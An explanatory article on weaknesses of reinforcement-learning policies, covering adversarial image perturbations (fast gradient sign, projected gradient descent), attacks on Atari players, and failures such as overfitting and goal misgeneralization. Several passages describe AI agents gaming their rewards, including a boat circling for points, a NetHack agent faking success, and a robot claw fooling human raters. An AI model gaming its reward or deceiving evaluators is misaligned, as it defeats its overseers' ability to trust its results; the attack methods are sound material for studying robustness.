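# Weaknesses of neural networks in reinforcement learning and their exploitation by attackers

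## Before 2017: reinforcement learning, and how image classifiers were fooled

A neural network trained to play the Atari game Pong takes the screen image as input and moves a paddle to return the ball. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) changed the brightness values of that image by amounts too small for a person to see or for an ordinary 8-bit image to record. The change made the network choose a different action, miss the ball and lose the point.

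Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. It is used to train programs that play games and steer robots and, since 2022, to shape language models. Most of these programs contain a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that training sets in small steps. These networks fail in ways that their average scores don't show, and an attacker can cause the failures on purpose. Some of the weaknesses affect neural networks in general, and researchers first found them in image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures. Others come from learning by reward. Telling the two kinds apart takes some knowledge of both fields as they stood in early 2017, when the first attacks on game-playing agents appeared.

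### Learning by reward

The standard description of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy (symbol π) maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. In an Atari game, the state is the console's internal memory, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. The agent observes only the screen, and different states can produce the same screen. For example, a still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this partially observed process as the general case and the fully observed one as a simplification.

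The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

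Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. An agent with the exact Q-values would need nothing else, since the best action is always the one with the highest value.

A deep Q-network estimates these values from pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters across the picture. Networks of this type had just transformed image recognition. The input is the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the output is one estimated Q-value per joystick action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. It stores each step (screens, action, reward, next screens) in a replay memory of the last million frames and draws random batches of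 32 steps from it. For each step it computes a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value the network assigns to the next screens, and adjusts the weights to move the old estimate towards the target. After 10 million frames per game, this design beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. A 2015 version played 49 games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this version computed the targets with a frozen copy of the weights, updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift at every update. The network had no built-in description of objects such as balls or paddles. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

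Policy-gradient methods optimise the policy network directly instead of deriving a policy from Q-values (*Back to Basics*, 2018). The network outputs a probability for each action. The program chooses actions according to these probabilities for a while, then compares the return G that followed each action with V(s), the return expected from that state. It then moves the weights along (G − V(s)) · ∇ log π(a|s), which makes an action more probable if its return was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Two such methods recur in the attack literature. In A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a second output of the network, the critic, supplies V(s), and many copies of the program play at once. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) gathers whole episodes before each update and limits how much the update can change the action probabilities.

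In a two-player game, the environment includes an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s, using a network with a single hidden layer, and reached a superhuman level. Mnih and colleagues recount that early attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and that many researchers thought backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead the program into varied positions. Self-play alone produces only the positions that the program's own style of play leads to, so an opponent with a very different style can reach positions on which the program has had little practice.

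Learning from labelled images is easier than reinforcement learning. The training set is fixed, the learning method can treat the examples as independent, and each one comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, Mnih and colleagues point out, the network learns from a single number, the reward, which is often rare and noisy and may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Successive screens are nearly alike, and the data shift as the policy changes. For example, if the network comes to favour moving left, most of its new training screens will show the left side of the game. The targets also change during training because they depend on the network's own estimates. Random draws from the replay memory reduce the problems of similar and shifting data, but they do not supply the right answers.

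### What an attacker can touch

An attacker can interfere at several places in this loop:

- the observations, by altering what the policy receives while the true state of the world stays the same (an input perturbation);
- the actions, by changing a command on its way from the policy to the motor or the game;
- the rewards from which the agent learns;
- the environment, for instance by moving an object or changing how slippery a floor is;
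- other agents, by taking over an opponent or a second vehicle on the road;
- the training data, such as stored experience or human feedback.

Tampering with rewards or training data works only while the agent is still learning. An attacker can also use the other routes against a finished policy, whose weights normally no longer change. The attack literature calls this policy the victim. Attacks on observations are usually limited by a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the maximum amount any input value may change.

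Attackers also differ in their access to the victim. With white-box access, the attacker knows the weights and can calculate how changing the input affects the output. With grey-box access, the attacker can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the weights. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the victim's actions or has no access to the victim at all. Usage of these terms varies. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) call attacks "zero order" when the attacker can only submit queries. The black-box attacker of Huang and colleagues has no access to the victim, but has the game simulator and, in one variant, also knows the training algorithm.

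### The first adversarial images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier give x + r a chosen wrong label l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Because the exact answer is hard to compute, they instead minimized c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), the weighted size of the change plus the classifier's error measured against l. They adjusted the weight c until the classifier gave the label l.

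The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. One of these networks, AlexNet, which was behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and is convolutional, labelled randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is less than two brightness levels out of 255. Random noise is far less harmful. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 cut accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable.

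The altered digits also fooled networks they were not designed for, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured it by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training two different networks on one half and a third on the other. Digits altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Noise of about the same size caused error rates of 2 to 3%. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the error rate from noise stayed below 3%. Transfer therefore depended heavily on the size of the change and on shared training data. None of the networks in this test was convolutional, and the paper has no transfer figures for AlexNet.

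To explain adversarial inputs, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that such inputs are extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every ordinary image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000, excluding the normalisation steps. Because this product is only an upper limit, its large size doesn't prove whether adversarial images exist, though a small product would have proved that they don't.

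### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler cause. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the products. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, each product grows by ε times the size of its weight. The sum therefore grows by ε·m·n, where m is the mean absolute weight. The effect on the output increases with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

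An Atari player's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker can change every value by up to 0.001, the output of a linear unit can shift by up to 0.001 × 28,224 × m, or about 28m, where m is the average magnitude of the unit's weights. To get the same shift by changing one input of average weight, the attacker would have to change it by about 28, far more than its range allows. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest difference the image can represent.

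Random noise has much less effect because most of its changes cancel out. If every weight has size m and each change is 0.001 with a random sign, the typical shift is 0.001 × √28,224 × m, or about 0.17m, which is 1/168 of the shift from the deliberate change.

This arithmetic applies to a unit connected to the whole input. In a deep Q-network, each first-layer filter covers only 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 values, which allows a shift of only 0.26m. The argument applies to the network's output only if all the layers together behave almost linearly near the given input, with the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input value) replacing the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they do, because designers prefer units that are linear over wide ranges, which are easier to train. Rounding to 8 bits also erases a change of 0.001, so an attacker has to alter the numbers inside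 the software, after the picture has become an array of decimals.

### One step, then many

The linear view leads directly to a method of attack. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost that training minimises, for weights θ, input x and correct label y. If J is close to a straight line around x, the most damaging change within the budget is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase J. The sign function keeps that direction but discards the size, so every pixel moves by the full ε. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass through the network, while the earlier search took many.

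With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, which is built from piecewise-linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. People can still read the altered digits without trouble, but a change of 0.25 is easy to see, so these figures don't measure how well invisible attacks work.

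Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single step into a series of small ones:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y))).

Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, and Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The researchers changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and took 20 steps when the budget was 16 levels. They also printed altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them. Such attacks therefore do not always need access to the software, provided the changes are large enough to survive printing.

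Mądry and colleagues later used the same procedure, which they called projected gradient descent, and started it from random points within the allowed perturbation. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and they used the method as their standard test of defences.

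Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the direction of the change matters most, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, then a change in one direction will work against many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that the stronger multi-step attacks transferred less well than single-step ones, and recommended single-step attacks when the attacker has no access to the victim network.

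In August 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that an image and its altered version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, which assumes that the network is linear between the two images. The argument that the effects of many small changes add up still largely holds, because they do so as long as most slopes keep their sign between the two images. Later research turned to the patterns that networks learn from their data, called non-robust features.

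### Training on attacked images

The obvious remedy is adversarial training: attack the network while it learns and give it the altered images with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small digit network, but their search was too slow for wide use. With the fast gradient sign method it became cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mix of the ordinary cost and the cost on attacked inputs,

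0.5 · J(θ, x, y) + 0.5 · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)), y),

and computed new attacks against the current weights throughout training. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still erred, its average confidence was 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size achieved next to nothing, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and to Inception v3, a large convolutional classifier. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 against a single-step attack that pushes each image towards the label the network considers least likely. The table gives the share of images the classifier labelled correctly at an attack budget of 16 brightness levels.

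| Training | Clean images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial (single-step) | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

The network was almost as accurate on images altered by the attack it had trained on as on clean images, but it had no defense against the multi-step version of that attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that training on multi-step attacks did not help either, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

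They also found that a defence can look better than it is. Networks trained on the fast gradient sign method sometimes scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack uses the correct label to compute the change and the network had learned to infer the label from that change. They named this effect label leaking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) described a related problem, in which a network trained on single-step attacks learns to bend its cost surface until a straight line no longer approximates it. The single-step attack then changes the image in a poor direction, but the network remains vulnerable to other attacks.

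In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues put the aim into one formula. Training should find the weights θ that minimise the expected cost under the worst permitted change δ:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. Large enough networks, trained with projected gradient descent as the attack, kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tested. The first attacks on game-playing policies had appeared several months earlier.

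### Why policies might have been harder to attack

In early 2017, Huang and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that these findings about image classifiers would apply to reinforcement learning. A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy gathers its own during training, and both the algorithm and the random starting weights influence which screens it sees. Two policies for the same game might therefore rely on different features of the screen, and some algorithms might produce policies that resist attack. An attacker without access to the victim might compute an attack on a separately trained policy and find that it doesn't work on the victim.

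The classifier results gave some support to the worry about transfer. In the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, transfer was much weaker between networks that had no training images in common, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to networks learning similar weights for the same task. There was less reason to expect policies to resist white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the weights. The linear argument depends on the number of inputs and how the network responds to them, not on whether labels or rewards shaped the weights. A deep Q-network has the same kinds of filters and piecewise-linear units as an image classifier, and an attacker can change 28,224 inputs. By this reasoning, white-box attacks should have worked against policies too, so transfer was the more open question when Huang and colleagues tested both on four Atari games.

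## From 2016: failures that need no attacker

A few weeks before Huang and colleagues published their attacks on Atari players, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent that failed without any interference. Attackers can exploit such failures, and may only have to recreate the conditions under which a policy already goes wrong. An agent can collect reward without doing the job, memorise the settings it trained in, or learn a goal that happened to match the intended one during training.

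### High reward without the intended result

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent using the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

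The learning algorithm did its work correctly, since under this reward circling paid more than racing. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which pays for intermediate steps to make the final goal easier to learn. A shaping reward can change which policy is best, unless it is "potential-based", meaning that it has the form

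F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each state, such as the distance covered along the course. With γ = 1, a boat that returns to its starting point loses exactly as much as it has gained, so circling pays nothing. The CoastRunners targets paid again on every lap.

Choosing the reward more carefully helps, but the guarantees it can give are limited. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* compares the true reward, which the designer cares about, with the proxy used in training. The pair is "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. If the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that chooses actions by probabilities), a pair is unhackable only when one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes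 each action in each state. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small shift in them raises one return and lowers the other. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the harmful shift, and the paper shows that useful unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies.

Later cases show how varied the loopholes are. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them new and first-hand. They separate cases where the reward is flawed from cases where the environment permits something its designers never considered, but they say the boundary is fuzzy.

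Agents that fought battles in the computer game StarCraft II earned rewards for damaging the enemy's health or shields, but one type of enemy had shields that regenerate. The agents learned to let damaged enemies recover and then hit them again, instead of destroying them.

OpenAI had suggested human feedback as one remedy for bad rewards, but it can fail in a similar way. In a 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot claw and picked the one where the claw came closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

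In other cases the reward was reasonable, but the environment had a flaw that agents could exploit. Agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelter. In early StarCraft experiments, agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought competently. The reward rose steadily, so the researchers thought training was going well.

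Another agent learned to play the shooting game Doom entirely inside a neural network trained to predict how the game unfolds. It found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game. In effect, ordinary training had searched for inputs on which the predictive network makes mistakes, much as an attacker searches for images that fool a classifier.

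Better learning methods can find loopholes that weaker ones miss. One task in the dungeon game NetHack requires the agent to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods often failed at this task, but an agent trained with the help of a language model's judgements of progress reached an apparent success rate of 40%. It had stayed on the first level and used a trick that earlier algorithms had never found. The agent killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at random. Often, a monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

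A collection of anecdotes can't show how often reward hacking happens, but it does help locate the cause. Dharna and colleagues include a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search configured a physical circuit without a neural network. The researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The search instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, and these signals were stable enough to score well. Reward hacking therefore comes from optimising an imperfect score and doesn't require a neural network.

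### Memorised training settings

An agent can also earn the right reward for the right behaviour but fail as soon as its surroundings change. Atari games made this easy to overlook. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the standard software for Atari experiments started every game in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome. An agent could therefore reach state-of-the-art scores by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, many researchers added randomness, for example by varying the start or sometimes repeating the previous action.

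*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) systematically examined standard agents and found several kinds of overfitting, in which a program does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. The agents could memorise particular mazes from a randomly generated training set, and the usual ways of adding randomness often failed to prevent this.

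In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many levels an agent must train on before it can handle new ones. They built a game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a number, so levels are practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new random level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved by a three-layer convolutional network, taken from the 2015 Atari program, and by a deeper convolutional network.

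| Training levels | Three-layer network, seen levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, seen levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had seen but only two thirds of the new ones. The deeper network needed far fewer training levels to close this gap. With 4,000, its success rate was about 2 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with about 12 points lower for the three-layer network.

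The number of levels required also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tested the deeper network, with memory added, on a maze game. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap did not disappear until the training set reached 128,000 mazes. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), the gap became narrow at about 1,000 generated dungeons. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a wider suite of games and found substantial overfitting in most of them after training on 500 levels each.

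Image classifiers overfit too, and remedies from supervised learning also worked in reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap by penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training and covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles. Making some of the agent's actions random helped more than any of these. That seems to conflict with the results of Zhang and colleagues, although Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a lot between games. Reinforcement learning was more unusual in its testing, since its most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing, which hid the overfitting.

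### The wrong goal from a correct reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In testing, the coin lay in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A shortage of training levels is very unlikely to explain this, since Cobbe and colleagues had found almost no gap between training and test performance at 16,000 levels with a similar network.

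The training reward could not tell "collect the coin" from "reach the end", because in every training level the agent did both at the same moment. Suppose the designer had rewarded reaching the end instead. Every training episode would have produced the same return:

G(coin) = G(end).

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method in which the reward affects the weight updates only through the return G and the estimate V(s). Two runs with the same starting weights and random choices, one with each reward, would therefore make identical updates and end with identical policies. Further training on the same kind of level could not have corrected the agent.

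Since the reward doesn't distinguish between the two goals, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn stand-in goals that use simpler features or offer more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Moving right is useful from the first step of a level, whereas the coin usually comes into view only near the end.

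A success rate alone can make this failure look like partial competence. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right, past it. Its small advantage over the baseline might only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

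Even "reach the end" was an imprecise description of what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. The critic, which supplies V(s), gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The policy had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value the wall rather than the coin.

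Varied training can separate the goals. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. But a little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

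### One robot, three failures

A robot trained to carry parcels to the reception desk of an office building could fail in each of these ways.

Suppose the robot earns a reward whenever a scale on the desk registers a parcel. It learns to put a parcel down, pick it up and put it down again. This is called reward hacking. The robot earns a high reward but never delivers most of the parcels, even though it is working in the same building where it trained.

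Now suppose the company fixes the reward, so that each parcel counts once and must stay on the desk, but trains the robot in only ten buildings. The robot memorises those buildings. In an eleventh, it turns where the corridors in the training buildings turned, and drives into a wall. Its reward is low and its driving no longer serves any purpose.

Finally, suppose the company keeps the correct reward and trains the robot in 100,000 simulated buildings, all with the desk beside the lift. In a building with the desk at the far end of the hall, the robot steers smoothly around people and furniture to the lift and leaves the parcel there. The robot is still competent, but it has learned the wrong goal, so the reward is again low.

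The remedies also differ. The company can stop the reward hacking by correcting the reward, and the memorising by adding more buildings. To correct the wrong goal, it needs buildings where the desk is not beside the lift, because another 100,000 with the old arrangement would not help.

Langosco and colleagues devised a formal test to distinguish lost competence from a wrong goal. When reward is low, they compare the probability of the agent's path under a range of policies that each pursue some goal with its probability under a range of policies that pursue none. If the goal-seeking policies explain the path better, the agent has the wrong goal. In a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random away from one memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments,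 so in most games researchers still have to judge by watching what the agent does.

### What an attacker would need

There are two other weaknesses. One is sensitivity to tiny input changes, which image classifiers also have. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) reports it in Atari policies, even after training designed to make them robust. The other is narrow experience of opponents, which can result from self-play. The table lists what an attacker would need to exploit each weakness, inferred from how each failure works.

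| Failure mode | What brings it out | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A way to earn reward without doing the job | Influence over the reward or the environment during training; against a finished policy, the means to place the exploited feature, such as a reappearing target, in its path |
| Memorised training settings | Surroundings unlike those in training | Control over the surroundings, such as the layout or the floor surface, and a rough idea of what training covered |
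| Wrong goal | A situation in which the learned and intended goals differ | Knowledge of the learned goal, perhaps from watching the agent, and the ability to create that situation, for instance by moving one object |
| Sensitivity to tiny input changes | A small change in a carefully chosen direction | Access to the observations, plus the victim's weights, the ability to query it, or a similar network on which to compute the change |
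| Narrow experience of opponents | A style of play that training rarely or never produced | A place in the game as an opponent, and usually many practice games against the victim |

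## 2017: small changes to the screen defeat Atari players

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. For each game, they trained five policies with each of three learning algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), TRPO and A3C, starting from different random weights. They kept the policies that came within 80% of the maximum score, up to three for each pair of game and algorithm. Some pairs had fewer, and A3C produced only one good enough policy for Seaquest. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten episodes.

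All the policies used the network design of the 2013 Atari program, which had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units. At each decision, the attacker altered the four screens before they reached the network.

### An attack without a correct label

The fast gradient sign method raises the cost J(θ, x, y), so it needs a correct label y. Nobody labels the screens of a game with the correct joystick move. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that a trained policy plays well and used its own most probable action, a*, as the label. The cost becomes

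J = −log π(a*|x),

and adding ε · sign(∇ₓJ) to the screens makes a* less probable. Kurakin and colleagues had used the same substitute on image classifiers when the true label was not available.

A deep Q-network needs one more step. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so as a policy it gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. A tiny change to the screen nearly always leaves these probabilities exactly as they were. The gradient is then zero, and the attacker learns nothing about which way to push the pixels. Huang and colleagues got round this by turning the Q-values into graded probabilities with the softmax function,

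p(a) = exp(Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(Q(x, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose only two moves are available, and the network estimates 0.80 for "up" and 0.78 for "down". The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, which change smoothly with every pixel, so the gradient points to the changes that lower "up" relative to "down". The researchers used the softmax only to compute the attack. During play the network still picked the highest Q-value, and it would switch to "down" every time once the two estimates had changed places.

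This attack pushes the policy away from its preferred action but does not account for what happens next. Any wrong label from a classifier is an error, but the second-best move in a game may be almost as good as the best. Counting changed actions would therefore be a poor measure of the harm, and Huang and colleagues used the score instead.

### Three limits on the change

The usual limit applies to the change in each input value separately. Huang and colleagues compared it with two limits on the overall size of the change. In the table, d is the number of input values, 28,224, and the last column gives the most damaging change if the loss is approximately linear near the input.

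| Limit | Rule | Allowance at ε = 0.001 | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | No value changes by more than ε | 0.001 per value | Every value moves by ε |
| ℓ2 norm | The square root of the summed squares is at most ε√d | 0.168 in total | Each value moves in proportion to its gradient |
| ℓ1 norm | The absolute changes add up to at most εd | 28.2 in total | The most influential values move as far as they can |

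With the ℓ1 limit and ε = 0.001, an attacker can turn 28 black input values fully white and leave the other 28,196 unchanged. In one Pong example, the most effective change within the ℓ1 limit was to paint a "fake" ball below the real one. The DQN policy moved its paddle wrongly and lost the point. A person could see this change and might be fooled by it too, but could not see the changes made by the ℓ∞ attack on the same game.

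For the same ε, ℓ1 attacks lowered scores the most. The limits are matched so that any change within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and any change within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit. This partly explains the result, because the ℓ1 attacker has the widest choice of changes. The experiment also shows that the straight-line estimate remains useful even when a few pixels change by a large amount, where it could easily have failed.

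### What a budget of 0.001 did

The attacks significantly lowered scores in every game and for every learning algorithm tested. In many cases, changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, too small for an 8-bit image to record, cut the score by half or more.

Learning from reward therefore did not protect these policies, though some algorithms produced more resistant ones than others. DQN policies were the most fragile, especially under ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a DQN policy changes its action as soon as another action has the highest Q-value. A3C and TRPO policies sample actions from a probability distribution, so they still sometimes take the original action after an attack has made it less likely. The comparison between algorithms is less certain than the overall drop in scores, because there were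 at most three policies per pair of algorithm and game and ten episodes per result.

### Attacks computed on another policy

Huang and colleagues then tested attackers who had no access to the victim's weights, at two levels of knowledge. These attackers had to compute each change on a different policy and hope that it would also work on the victim.

In the better-informed case, the attacker knows the game simulator, the network design, the training algorithm and its settings, but not the random starting weights. The attacker can train another policy the same way as the victim's and compute the change on it. In the other case, the attacker also doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings, and computes the change on a policy trained with a different algorithm. The researchers tried every pairing of their best policies in both cases.

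The attacks did less harm when the attacker knew less about the victim. Changes computed on the victim were the most harmful, followed by those computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, then those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even the last kind lowered scores significantly in most games, particularly with larger budgets. With the ℓ1 limit, transfer between algorithms was nearly as damaging as a direct attack for most combinations of game and algorithm. This may be because policies for the same game respond to the same few objects, however they were trained, so a fake ball would probably mislead any policy that tracks the ball.

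These tests show that an attacker can manage without the victim's weights, but the conditions were favourable. Every policy had the same network design and received its screens in the same format, even when the algorithms differed. The attacker also had the victim's game to train on. (Transfer between different games is a separate matter.)

### Noise, reused changes and retraining

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) independently reported similar attacks in May 2017. They studied only A3C playing Pong, with a smaller input of 42 by 42 pixels, but asked several questions that Huang and colleagues had not.

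The researchers first compared the attack with random noise, adding to each pixel a random amount between 0 and β. Noise with β up to 0.02 barely affected the agent's play, while noise with β of 0.05 or more severely damaged it. The fast gradient sign method defeated the agent with ε = 0.001. The agent could therefore tolerate random changes up to twenty times as large as the deliberate ones that beat it.

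The linear explanation predicts this kind of gap. If a linear unit weights half of the 1,764 input values by m and the other half by −m, a deliberate change of 0.001 per value shifts its output by 1.76m. Random noise between 0 and 0.02 typically shifts it by only about 0.24m.

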